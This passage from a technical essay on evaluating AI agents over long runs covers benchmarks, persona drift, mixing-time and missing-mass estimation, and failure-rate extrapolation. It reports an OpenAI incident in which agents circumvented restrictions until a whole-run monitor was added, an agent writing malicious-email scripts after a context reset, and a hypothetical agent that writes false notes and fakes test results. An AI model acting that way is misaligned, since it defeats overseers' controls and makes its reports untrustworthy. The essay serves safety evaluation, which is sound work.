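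OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging one action at a time, and can stop the run. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

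The account doesn't give the number of runs, steps or failures, so it doesn't show how common such actions were or how much the safeguards reduced them. It also can't isolate the effect of run length, because earlier models stopped when they met an obstacle, and longer tests of those models would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

### Three ways in which length matters

OpenAI's account includes two mechanisms. A persistent agent makes more attempts, so it has more chances to do harm. An agent that forgets its instructions becomes more likely to misbehave as the run goes on. Other agents, such as the two-mode agent, suddenly switch into a bad mode and stay there. These three patterns call for different tests.

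| Pattern | What changes during a run | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Added opportunity | Nothing: the risk per attempt is constant, but the attempts add up | Let the agent keep trying after it meets an obstacle, and count failures per attempt |
| Slow degradation | The agent or its work gets gradually worse | Give the same task at several points in a long run |
| Lasting bad mode | The agent's behaviour changes suddenly and stays changed | Make many runs of medium length, and continue them after the first failure |

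Short runs can measure a constant risk of failure fairly well, provided that failures don't depend on events hundreds of steps earlier. They are bad at revealing slow degradation because most of the decline comes after they end. They may capture a sudden shift into a bad mode, but they usually end too soon to show how long the mode lasts.

A final score alone does not show which of the three patterns occurred. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test of long runs, had agents operate a simulated vending machine. Every subtask was simple, but performance often deteriorated over time. According to *AutoVend* (2026), the successor Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete with each other, each running one machine. Benchmarks like these mainly score how much money the business accumulates. An agent that earns half of what it should might have become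 steadily less competent, stopped working midway through the year, or made one disastrous purchase. Weekly records of sales, stock and cash would show which of these happened.

### More attempts at the same risk

Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle succeeds with probability 1/200. An agent that gives up after ten attempts gets past it about 5% of the time. One that makes up to 200 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, even though its behaviour does not change during the run. If the agent learns from its failed attempts, the risk rises faster. A test that ends when the agent first meets a restriction will underestimate what a persistent agent can do.

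A constant risk can also make long tasks look worse than they are. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested agents on chains of instructions in web applications, for example to create an email label, rename it and apply it to a message. The same agent worked through the whole chain without a reset, and a program checked the state of the application after each instruction. An untrained model with eight billion parameters never completed a chain of more than one instruction. After training on examples from a stronger model, it did much better:

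| Instructions in the chain | Chains completed | Prediction from the single-instruction rate | Success rate per instruction that would explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 21.6% | 74% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 76% |

The completion rate falls to a ninth of its starting value, but the success rate per instruction doesn't fall, so these results provide no evidence that the trained agent got worse as it went along. An evaluator who tested only single instructions would have underestimated its success on chains of ten by a factor of about eleven. All four percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 chains of each length, which would be too few to rule out moderate degradation.

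### Longer tasks or harder ones

The largest of these studies, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), varied the length of the task. It ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times in each of two set-ups, and completed 23,392 runs. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and scored each run by the weighted share of subtasks that the agent completed correctly. The table gives average scores for the basic set-up.

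| Type of task | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The software score fell by half, while the document processing score hardly changed. But these times are how long the tasks take a person, and the agents' runs were all short. The paper gives the maximum as 50 steps in one place and 70 in another, both well below the 200 steps in the two-mode agent's tests. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long may need 15 to 25.

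Much of the decline in software probably comes from the longer tasks being harder. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Failures that early are probably not caused by the accumulated effects of a long run.

Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, because agents tend to persist in their mistakes. If an agent completes a short task with probability p, and a longer task is like four short ones in a row, then with independent errors it should complete the longer task with probability p⁴. For Qwen3 30B, this formula predicts a success rate of 33.0% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and the actual rate was 22.2%. But for eight of the ten models, the formula's prediction is too low. For example, it predicts 30% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which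 succeeded 63% of the time.

Persistent errors wouldn't necessarily make long tasks less reliable. If the same number of errors cluster in fewer runs, more runs will be free of errors. Results from τ-bench, an earlier benchmark that Khanal and colleagues cite, show similar clustering. GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt. If it had the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It actually did so 25% of the time, probably because it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all.

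The study gives a good reason not to choose an agent by its results on short tasks. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B completed about 75% and 76% of the shortest tasks, but 55% and 34% of the longest. Usage limits can also distort longer evaluations. In a preliminary run, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Evaluators should therefore report how many of the planned runs finished.

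### Work that gets gradually worse

Software projects provide the clearest evidence of slow degradation. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent received a new specification and had to extend its own earlier code. It couldn't see its earlier conversation, so its earlier decisions could affect its later work only through the files it had left.

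The study measured whether the code became harder to maintain, as well as whether it worked. One measure, *erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f)

erosion = (mass of all functions with C > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Here C(f) is the number of independent paths through function f, and L(f) is its number of lines. For example, a program might have one function with 100 lines and 20 paths, and ten functions with 25 lines and two paths each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is about 0.67. The agents' code averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source projects.

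Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the open-source projects. In one case, Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Across all attempts, the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Yet the pass rate on one group of hidden tests that checked each new specification's features in detail fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. An evaluator who looked only at those tests would have seen little of the decline.

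Other tests did show a decline, with the pass rate on core features falling from 64.6% to 35.5%. This doesn't prove that the agents' messy code caused the failures, because later specifications may also have been harder. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as it did per commit in the human projects, but these rates aren't directly comparable because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit can be a small correction.

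Orlanski and colleagues also told three models to avoid common kinds of bad code. Average erosion fell by 34% to 58%, but only GPT 5.4's code improved from the first checkpoint to the last. The instruction mostly lowered the starting level of erosion and left the rate of decline much the same, so a test of the first version alone would have suggested that the instruction had solved the problem.

An evaluator can test whether an agent is getting worse or its tasks are getting harder by giving it the same tasks at different points in a run. Suppose an agent starts by completing 90% of its tasks and loses one percentage point every 1,000 steps. After 200 steps, its success rate is 89.8%, and detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about 350,000 test tasks at each point. After 10,000 steps, the rate is 80%, and about 200 tasks at each point would be enough. The evaluator could save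 the agent's memory and files at both points in several runs and give each task to a new copy restored from the saved state, so that the tests don't affect the runs.

### Changes in the agent's persona

In *persona drift*, a model gradually departs from the assistant character its developer gave it. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied this in 57 coding sessions. It measured drift in four Anthropic models at 12 points along a representative session of 9,643 steps, and also tested a wider group of 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. The paper also examined 169 occasions when software had replaced part of the conversation with a summary. The average change in its measure was −0.03, too small to count as a difference by the standard set in advance.

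Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one stayed nearly unchanged over the first 1,500. A 200-step test could therefore have caught many of these changes if it had scored the agent's persona, which mattered more here than the length of the run. Similarly, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

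The subject of a conversation can matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, and measured how far the model's internal activity moved away from its usual assistant persona. The model drifted only slightly when it helped with coding or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A long test on coding alone could therefore miss drift that would appear within a few turns of emotional conversation. The small drift in coding doesn't contradict *ContextEcho*, which used far longer sessions and measured drift differently.

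This is especially relevant to AI companions, whose users often want to talk about their feelings. *Best friends, not forever* (Venkit et al., 2026) evaluates persona collapse and behavioural drift in AI companions over long horizons.

### Sudden changes that last

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents worked unsupervised for tens of hours. After a few hours, they became less active and often fell into idling loops. Automatic summaries of the conversation were not enough to prevent this, but restarting the session every hour helped, even though the agents kept their memory files. A one-hour test would probably have missed the problem.

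The researchers mention these loops as a practical difficulty, so their report is better evidence that idling happens than of how often. The task may also have contributed. Except in experiments with specific goals, the agents' first message was "Begin", and whenever they stopped, an automatic reply told them to continue doing whatever they wanted. An agent with a queue of customer requests might idle less.

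An agent's behavior can also change suddenly after a particular event. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI incident report from October. After a reset cleared an agent's context mid-task, the agent turned to an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts for it, but never ran them. A test that ends before the first reset cannot reveal this kind of failure, however many times the evaluator repeats it. Zava recommends forcing a reset in a test environment and checking what the agent does next. This would make even a short test informative, but only about events the evaluator thought to include.

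*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed populations of agents in five worlds for 15 days. The agents had lasting memories and more than 120 tools, and could vote for irreversible changes, including deleting other agents. Four of the worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. All five started with identical roles and conditions, but the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of an entire population.

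The collapse is an extreme case of a lasting bad mode, because a population with no surviving agents cannot recover by itself. But the study ran only one world under each condition, so it can't separate the effect of the model from chance. If every world had a one-in-five chance of collapse regardless of its model, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one of the five would collapse.

The worlds had visibly diverged within the first week, so a test half as long would have shown at least some of the differences. Agents with the same model also behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of themselves. Testing one agent alone may therefore show little about how it will behave in a group, however long the test is.

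Khanal and colleagues tried to detect sudden breakdowns automatically. They looked at the last five tool calls and computed their entropy, which is high when the agent switches between many different tools:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool i. The program recorded a "meltdown" if H exceeded 1.711 and was higher than it had been five steps earlier. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with 4% for each on the shortest tasks. Seven of the ten models had no recorded meltdowns on the longest tasks.

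However, the two models with the most meltdowns also had the best average scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. A simpler explanation is that the measure often counts normal work as a meltdown. Any five calls that involve at least four different tools exceed the threshold, and an agent could easily do this by listing a directory, reading a file, editing it and running a test. An agent that calls one tool repeatedly has an entropy of zero, so the program would miss some of the most obvious loops. Before relying on such a detector, an evaluator should check it against runs that people have labelled, including long ones.

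### Sessions without resets

Most benchmarks reset the agent after each task, so they can't show whether errors from one task affect the next. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) summarizes a study that tested this, *No Reset* (Froger and colleagues, 2026). The study turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory and files carried over. Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as this material accumulated. Training them on sequences instead of isolated tasks made them more reliable, including on new kinds of task. Voss's summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so an evaluator can't tell from it how much to correct a score from isolated tasks.

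Carrying information forward from earlier tasks can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents with and without this information. All five reached good solutions faster on average when they kept it, mostly because they found a first valid solution sooner, but their final results did not consistently improve. In one artificial sequence, the speed gains were larger on later tasks, which suggests that useful experience can accumulate as errors can.

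Adding a memory tool does not reliably bring this benefit. In Khanal and colleagues' second set-up, agents could write notes that appeared in their instructions at every later step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, the notes lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context-window space, and the runs were too short for the notes to be of much use later. The result may not apply to an agent that works for days and would otherwise lose track of what it has done.

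*LongDS-Bench* (2026) found signs of both effects in long data-analysis tasks. Agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stages than in the early ones. The paper suggests that they increasingly relied on earlier results and did less checking, which would make early errors harder to find. They may also have needed fewer steps because they had already loaded and explored the data.

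The researchers then reset the environment partway through and compared the agents' later answers with those from uninterrupted sessions. Resets helped on tasks where the uninterrupted agent had answered less than 30% of the later questions correctly, and hurt where it had answered more than 70%. They infer that a reset removes bad accumulated work but also destroys good work. This is plausible, but chance alone would produce some of the same pattern. With or without a reset, a second session will tend to do better on tasks where the first did unusually badly, and worse on tasks where the first did unusually well. To measure the effect of the reset itself, the researchers could run two uninterrupted sessions of every task, use the first to group the tasks, and compare the second with the reset session within each group.

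## Estimating the mixing time from the runs themselves

In most of these cases, someone found the failure only because a run happened to last long enough. For some Markov chains, an evaluator can use the log of a run to estimate how long the run should have been. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run. The chain must be reversible, and the evaluator must have a complete list of its states. Agents rarely meet either condition, so the result is best read as the most favourable case.

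With γ for the spectral gap and π_min for the long-run probability of the rarest state, the run needs a length of about

n ≈ 1 / (π_min · γ)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. For a relative error of ε, the length grows by a further factor of 1/ε².

### From counts to a mixing time

Suppose the log has n steps, each labelled with one of d states. The basic estimate takes four steps:

1. Compute π̂ᵢ, the share of steps spent in state i, and M̂ᵢⱼ, the share of consecutive pairs in which j follows i.
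2. Compute L̂ᵢⱼ = M̂ᵢⱼ / √(π̂ᵢ π̂ⱼ). For a reversible chain, the true version of this matrix is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues as the transition matrix P. The estimated version is slightly asymmetric, so average it with its transpose.
3. Find the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value and subtract that absolute value from one. The result is the estimated gap.
4. Put the estimated gap and the smallest π̂ᵢ into the bounds that connect the relaxation time to the mixing time.

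This works badly for slow chains, because a small error in the eigenvalue can be much larger than the gap. Hsu and colleagues therefore thin the run, keeping every second step, then every fourth, and so on. If γ is the gap of the original chain, the chain made of every a-th step has a gap of 1 − (1 − γ)ᵃ. They stop when the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, then use this formula to estimate γ. For the two-mode agent, this would typically happen at a = 4,096, where the thinned chain has a gap of 0.36. An error of 0.05 in that gap would still give an estimate of γ between 0.00009 and 0.00013, close to the true 0.00011.

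The evaluator can't tell how accurate this estimate is, because its margin of error depends on the unknown γ and π_min. For the confidence interval, Hsu and colleagues use the Markov property instead. Each time the chain visits state i, it draws the next state afresh from row i of P. The error in that row therefore depends on the number of visits to i, which the evaluator can count. With Nᵢ for that number and Nᵢⱼ for the number of moves from i to j, the estimate is

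P̂ᵢⱼ = (Nᵢⱼ + 1/d) / (Nᵢ + 1)

The procedure bounds the error in each entry and calculates how far those errors could shift the gap. The evaluator can repeat it whenever the run doubles in length, using a stricter confidence level each time, and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

A clean run of 2,000 steps shows why the interval matters. If the evaluator has listed "bad" as a possible state, the formula estimates the recovery probability as 1/2 because there are no data. The estimated relaxation time is then two steps, when the true one is about 9,091. But the error bound for the bad state divides by its number of visits, which is zero, so the interval correctly includes every possible gap.

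### Why the run has to be so long

A clean log is equally consistent with the two-mode agent and with the variant that recovers with probability 1/100 per step. The first has a mixing time of about 11,700 steps and the second about 136, so any estimate from such a log must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Hsu and colleagues' proof uses a similar pair of chains. Both enter a rare state with the same small probability r per step but leave it at different rates, so their spectral gaps are 1 and about 1/2. A run of at most 1/(4r) steps from the common state has at least a 75% chance of never visiting the rare state. Showing that a chain mixes quickly can therefore take a long run. For the agent that recovers quickly, it takes a run on the scale of 10,000 steps, about 74 times the agent's mixing time.

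With more states, the run has to be longer still. In a second proof, one of d states may be about twice as hard to leave as the others. The only way to find out is to visit every state, which takes on the order of d · log(d)/γ steps, even when all the states are almost equally common.

For a two-state chain that rarely switches, π_min · γ is the smaller of the two switching probabilities. For the two-mode agent that is q = 1/100,000, so the scale is 100,000 steps, which is about 8.5 mixing times and also the length of the whole deployment.

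Even 100,000 steps would not be enough for a useful estimate. A run of that length contains only 0.83 recoveries on average. The constants and logarithmic factors that the formula leaves out therefore matter a great deal:

| Goal for the two-mode agent | Steps in one run |
|---|---|
| First switch to the bad mode, on average | 10,000 |
| Mixing time | 11,700 |
| Scale given by 1/(π_min · γ) | 100,000 |
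| Gap known to within 20%, with 95% confidence | About 8.8 million |
| Hsu and colleagues' basic interval excludes a gap of zero | About 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The last number is so large because the procedure has to work for any reversible chain. It has to allow for small errors in the transition probabilities causing large errors in the stationary distribution, and this allowance is enormous for slow chains. If the chain has only two states, an evaluator can avoid the allowance by estimating p and q separately, because the gap is just p + q. About 80 round trips between the modes, or 8.8 million steps, would then give the 20% precision in the table.

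Hsu and colleagues also note that the problem becomes much easier if the evaluator can restart the chain from any state. The evaluator could then collect 100 switches into the bad mode and four recoveries in about 1.4 million steps, and get roughly the same precision. An ordinary test harness can't do this because it always restarts in the good mode.

More detailed labels make the labelled steps more likely to behave like a Markov chain, but they also require a longer run. With d labels, the rarest has a probability of at most 1/d. An agent with 1,000 labels and the two-mode agent's gap would need a run on the scale of at least nine million steps. In an earlier paper with the same title, Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) conclude that estimating the mixing time from data alone is intractable for very large state spaces. In that case, the evaluator would need to know something about the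 chain's structure.

### Agents that work in one direction

In a reversible chain, moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions. The product of the transition probabilities around any loop of states is therefore the same in either direction, which is easy to check in a log. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* applied this test to 140 triples of words produced by GPT-5 nano, and the two products agreed within measurement error.

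An agent that follows a workflow can fail the reversibility test completely. Suppose an agent plans, then edits, then tests, and after each test is equally likely to test again or return to planning. Multiplying the transition probabilities around this loop gives 1/2 in the order the agent works and zero in the reverse order, because the agent never goes from testing to editing.

Text that describes causes and effects also has a direction. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) uses language models to measure how much more probable a text is in its original order than in reverse. When only the order of the sentences was reversed, this difference tended to be larger for causally ordered texts than for others. It was statistically significant in three of five collections with GPT-2, and in all five with a larger model. An agent's log is mostly a record of actions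 and their results, so it probably has a strong direction too, although the experiment did not use agent logs.

Without reversibility, the matrix L is no longer symmetric, and small errors in its entries can cause much larger errors in its eigenvalues. Hsu and colleagues (2015) consider estimating the eigenvalues directly from P, but the resulting interval would shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)) instead of n^(−1/2). With ten states, halving its width could take about a million times as many steps instead of four. Even a perfect estimate of the ordinary gap would not give a good upper bound on the mixing time of a non-reversible chain.

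Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, solve both problems by estimating a different quantity. They take k steps forward with P and then k steps back with its time reversal P*:

P*(x, y) = π(y) P(y, x) / π(x)

The combined chain is always reversible, so it has a well-behaved gap. Dividing that gap by k and taking the largest value over all k gives the *pseudo-spectral gap*:

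γ_ps = max over k of (1/k) · gap((P*)ᵏ Pᵏ)

The planning agent shows why one step each way is not enough. From planning it always goes to editing, and editing can only have come from planning. One step forward and one back therefore always returns it to planning, which makes the combined gap zero, although the agent has a mixing time of only three steps. Two steps forward lead to testing, and two steps back from there lead to planning only half the time, so the combined gap is positive. The best k gives bounds on the mixing time of any chain that settles into a single stationary distribution from every start:

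1/(2γ_ps) ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ_ps) · ln(4e/π_min)

Their 2019 paper also gives confidence intervals computed from the data alone, but its guarantee for estimating γ_ps required a run on the scale of 1/(π_min · γ_ps³). For an agent with a pseudo-spectral gap of 0.00011 and a rarest state of probability 1/11, that is about 8 × 10¹² steps. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2022) reduced the scale to 1/(π_min · γ_ps), the same as in the reversible case, or 100,000 steps for this agent. But the shorter run only guarantees an estimate within a factor of six, so an evaluator could estimate a relaxation time of 9,091 steps as anywhere between about 1,500 and 55,000.

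*Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (Wolfer, 2019) estimates the mixing time without using eigenvalues. For each pair of starting states, the method compares where the chain is likely to be after s steps, and it repeats the comparison for different values of s. This determines the mixing time up to a small constant, whether or not the chain is reversible. But the evaluator still has to estimate a row of transition probabilities for every state, and the width of the confidence interval depends on the least-visited state.

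### States missing from the list

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows every state, so they give no warning of a bad mode that nobody has thought of.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much probability lies in states that a sample has missed, without knowing what those states are. For independent observations, the *Good-Turing estimate* of this *missing mass* is

(number of states seen exactly once) / n

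If 30 states each appear only once in 1,000 observations, the estimated chance that the next observation will show a new state is 3%. This is the share of observations that would have shown a new state if they had come after all the others.

Agents often stay in the same state for many steps, which makes the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass far too low. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) illustrates this with a chain that usually repeats its current state and occasionally draws a new one at random. Suppose it draws with probability 1/100 per step from 10,000 equally likely states. A run of 1,000 steps visits about 11 of them, so the missing mass is about 99.9%. But nearly every visited state repeats many times in a row, so the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 1%.

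Their correction leaves out a window of steps around each observation instead of the observation alone. It counts the share of steps whose state does not appear anywhere at least τ steps earlier or later:

M̂(τ) = (1/n) · #{ i : Xᵢ ≠ Xⱼ for every j with |i − j| ≥ τ }

With τ = 1, this is the original estimate. The window has to be about log(n/t_mix) times the mixing time, so that the steps outside it are almost independent of the one in the middle. The mean squared error is then at most of the order of (t_mix/n) · log(n/t_mix), however many states there are. Ignoring the constant, a chain with a mixing time of 11,700 steps would need a run of about 38 million steps for a typical error of five percentage points. If the run is shorter than the mixing time, no estimator can be reliable for every chain.

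For a clean 2,000-step run of the two-mode agent, the estimate depends entirely on the window. It is 0% for any window of up to 1,000 steps and 100% for any window of at least 2,000. The true missing mass is 91%, although the agent's chance of entering the unseen mode on the next step is only 1/10,000. Missing mass is a long-run share, so it can be large even when the agent is unlikely to enter the unseen mode in the next few hundred steps.

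The method is also partly circular, because the window must be longer than the mixing time, and the evaluator may be looking for unseen states in order to estimate the mixing time. Pananjady and colleagues suggest choosing the window from the data. They count how many steps in the last third of a run are in states that the first third never visited, then pick the smallest window for which the estimate from the first third roughly agrees. This procedure has no theoretical guarantee, and it doesn't help if the whole run stays in one mode.

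It did work well on passages from *A Tale of Two Cities*, where each word counts as a state. The missing mass fell from about 45% after 600 words to about 10% after 19,200, and the estimates followed it closely even though English prose is not a Markov chain. That is encouraging for agent logs, where coarse labels usually aren't Markov either. In *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025) extend the theory to a broader class of processes, including some whose observed labels depend on a hidden Markov chain. They still assume that the process has a stationary distribution and that the influence of past steps fades exponentially.

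That assumption rules out states that an agent can reach only late in a run. Suppose an agent's memory file outgrows its context window around step 50,000, and the agent then begins to lose its oldest instructions. A run of 20,000 steps might keep revisiting the same few hundred states, so the estimated missing mass would be close to zero with any reasonable choice of the estimator's window. That estimate could be accurate for an agent whose memory file never outgrows its context window, but it doesn't show what this agent will do after step 50,000.

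A large estimate is therefore more useful than a small one, because it shows that the run was too short or the labels too fine. Even an accurate small estimate doesn't show what the unseen states are. A missing mass of 0.1% could consist entirely of unusual search queries, or it could include deleting the customer database. In the long run, the agent would spend an average of 100 of every 100,000 steps in these unseen states.

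## Extending a measured failure rate to a longer deployment

An evaluator can put an upper limit on how often the agent fails under test conditions without knowing what the unseen states contain. Extending that limit from 200 steps to 100,000 is simple arithmetic, but the result depends almost entirely on how the risk changes after the test ends.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the others. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which falls as θ rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which this chance reaches 5%:

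(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure probability, θ, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If θ were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that θ is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

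After a thousand 200-step runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% per run. If the risk is the same at every step, the evaluator can count all 200,000 steps as trials, for a bound of 1.5 failures per 100,000 steps. These runs are enough to rule out the two-mode agent, which would produce such a record about once in 500 million attempts. But an agent that averaged 1.5 failures per 100,000 steps would fail at least once in 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, of deployments of that length.

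To keep the chance of failure over D steps below 5%, the rate r per step must satisfy 1 − e^(−rD) ≤ 0.05, so rD can be at most 0.0513. After N clean steps the bound on r is 3/N, which gives

N ≥ 3D / 0.0513 ≈ 58D

A deployment of 100,000 steps therefore needs about 5.8 million steps of testing without a failure, or 29,000 runs of 200 steps. If one of those runs contains a failure, the testing needed rises to about 9.2 million steps, or 92 times the deployment length.

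The 59 clean full-length runs that would support the deadline claim also take about 5.9 million steps, and they require no assumption about how the risk changes during a run. Assuming a constant rate therefore saves almost no steps, but it lets the evaluator do thousands of short runs in parallel.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand runs might consist of 50 tasks repeated 20 times each. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the evaluator has only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6% of tasks. Real agents fall between this case and full independence. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements published by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results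 on the rest.

### When the risk changes during a run

With τ again standing for the step of the first failure, the hazard rate at step t is

h(t) = Pr(τ = t | τ ≥ t)

and the *survival curve* gives the chance of getting past step t without a failure:

S(t) = Pr(τ > t) = (1 − h(1)) (1 − h(2)) … (1 − h(t))

The two-mode agent has a constant hazard of 1/10,000 per step. For the agent that first writes a false note and later starts faking test results, the hazard rises from close to zero at the start to about 1/56,000 at step 200 and about 1/10,100 at step 5,000. By step 5,000, one in ten of the runs that have not yet faked test results contains a false note.

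Runs of 200 steps provide no information about the hazard at step 5,000. The probability of a clean run is S(200), and the probability of a first failure at step t is S(t − 1) · h(t), for t up to 200. Neither expression contains h(5,000). Two agents with the same hazard up to step 200 therefore have the same chance of producing any given set of test results, however many runs there are and whatever their hazards are later. For example, one agent might have a hazard of one in ten million throughout, and another might have the same hazard up to step 200 and one in a thousand after that. The first would fail in 1% of deployments and the second in practically all of them.

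The evaluator therefore has to assume a shape for the hazard. A common choice is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A deployment 500 times as long as the test multiplies the exponent by 500ᵏ, so the value of k makes a huge difference:

| Shape k | Hazard | Upper bound on the chance of failure in 100,000 steps, after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed to bring the bound down to 5% |
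|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 12% | 2,400 |
| 1 | Constant | 78% | 29,000 |
| 1.2 | Rises slowly | 99% | 101,000 |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to the step number | Practically 100% | 14.6 million |

If an evaluator knew that the hazard never rises, they could safely use the constant-rate bound, because it would overstate the risk.

### Reading a hazard from task lengths

The best-known data on this question come from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

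Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Humans did better than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

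In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New Weibull fits gave a shape parameter k significantly below 1 for every model, meaning the hazard falls over time. The values were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. The change matters most at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes if its hazard were constant, but 37 seconds if k were 0.6. Ord notes that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so the true 99% horizons are unknown.

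METR's curves compare different tasks, not the early and late parts of the same run, so a falling hazard in them does not show that risk falls during a long deployment. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 0.01%. Even though the risk within each task never changes, the average hazard among the runs still going falls from about 0.5% at the start to 0.017% after 500 steps, because nearly all the runs on risky tasks have failed by then. A deployed agent that keeps receiving new tasks would keep getting risky ones.

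Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and a run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ). Two independent runs then both succeed with probability

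exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)ᵏ)

which is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If pairs of runs on one-hour tasks both succeed as often as single runs succeed on two-hour tasks, k is 1. If they match single runs on tasks of about 1.4 hours, k is 2 and the hazard rises.

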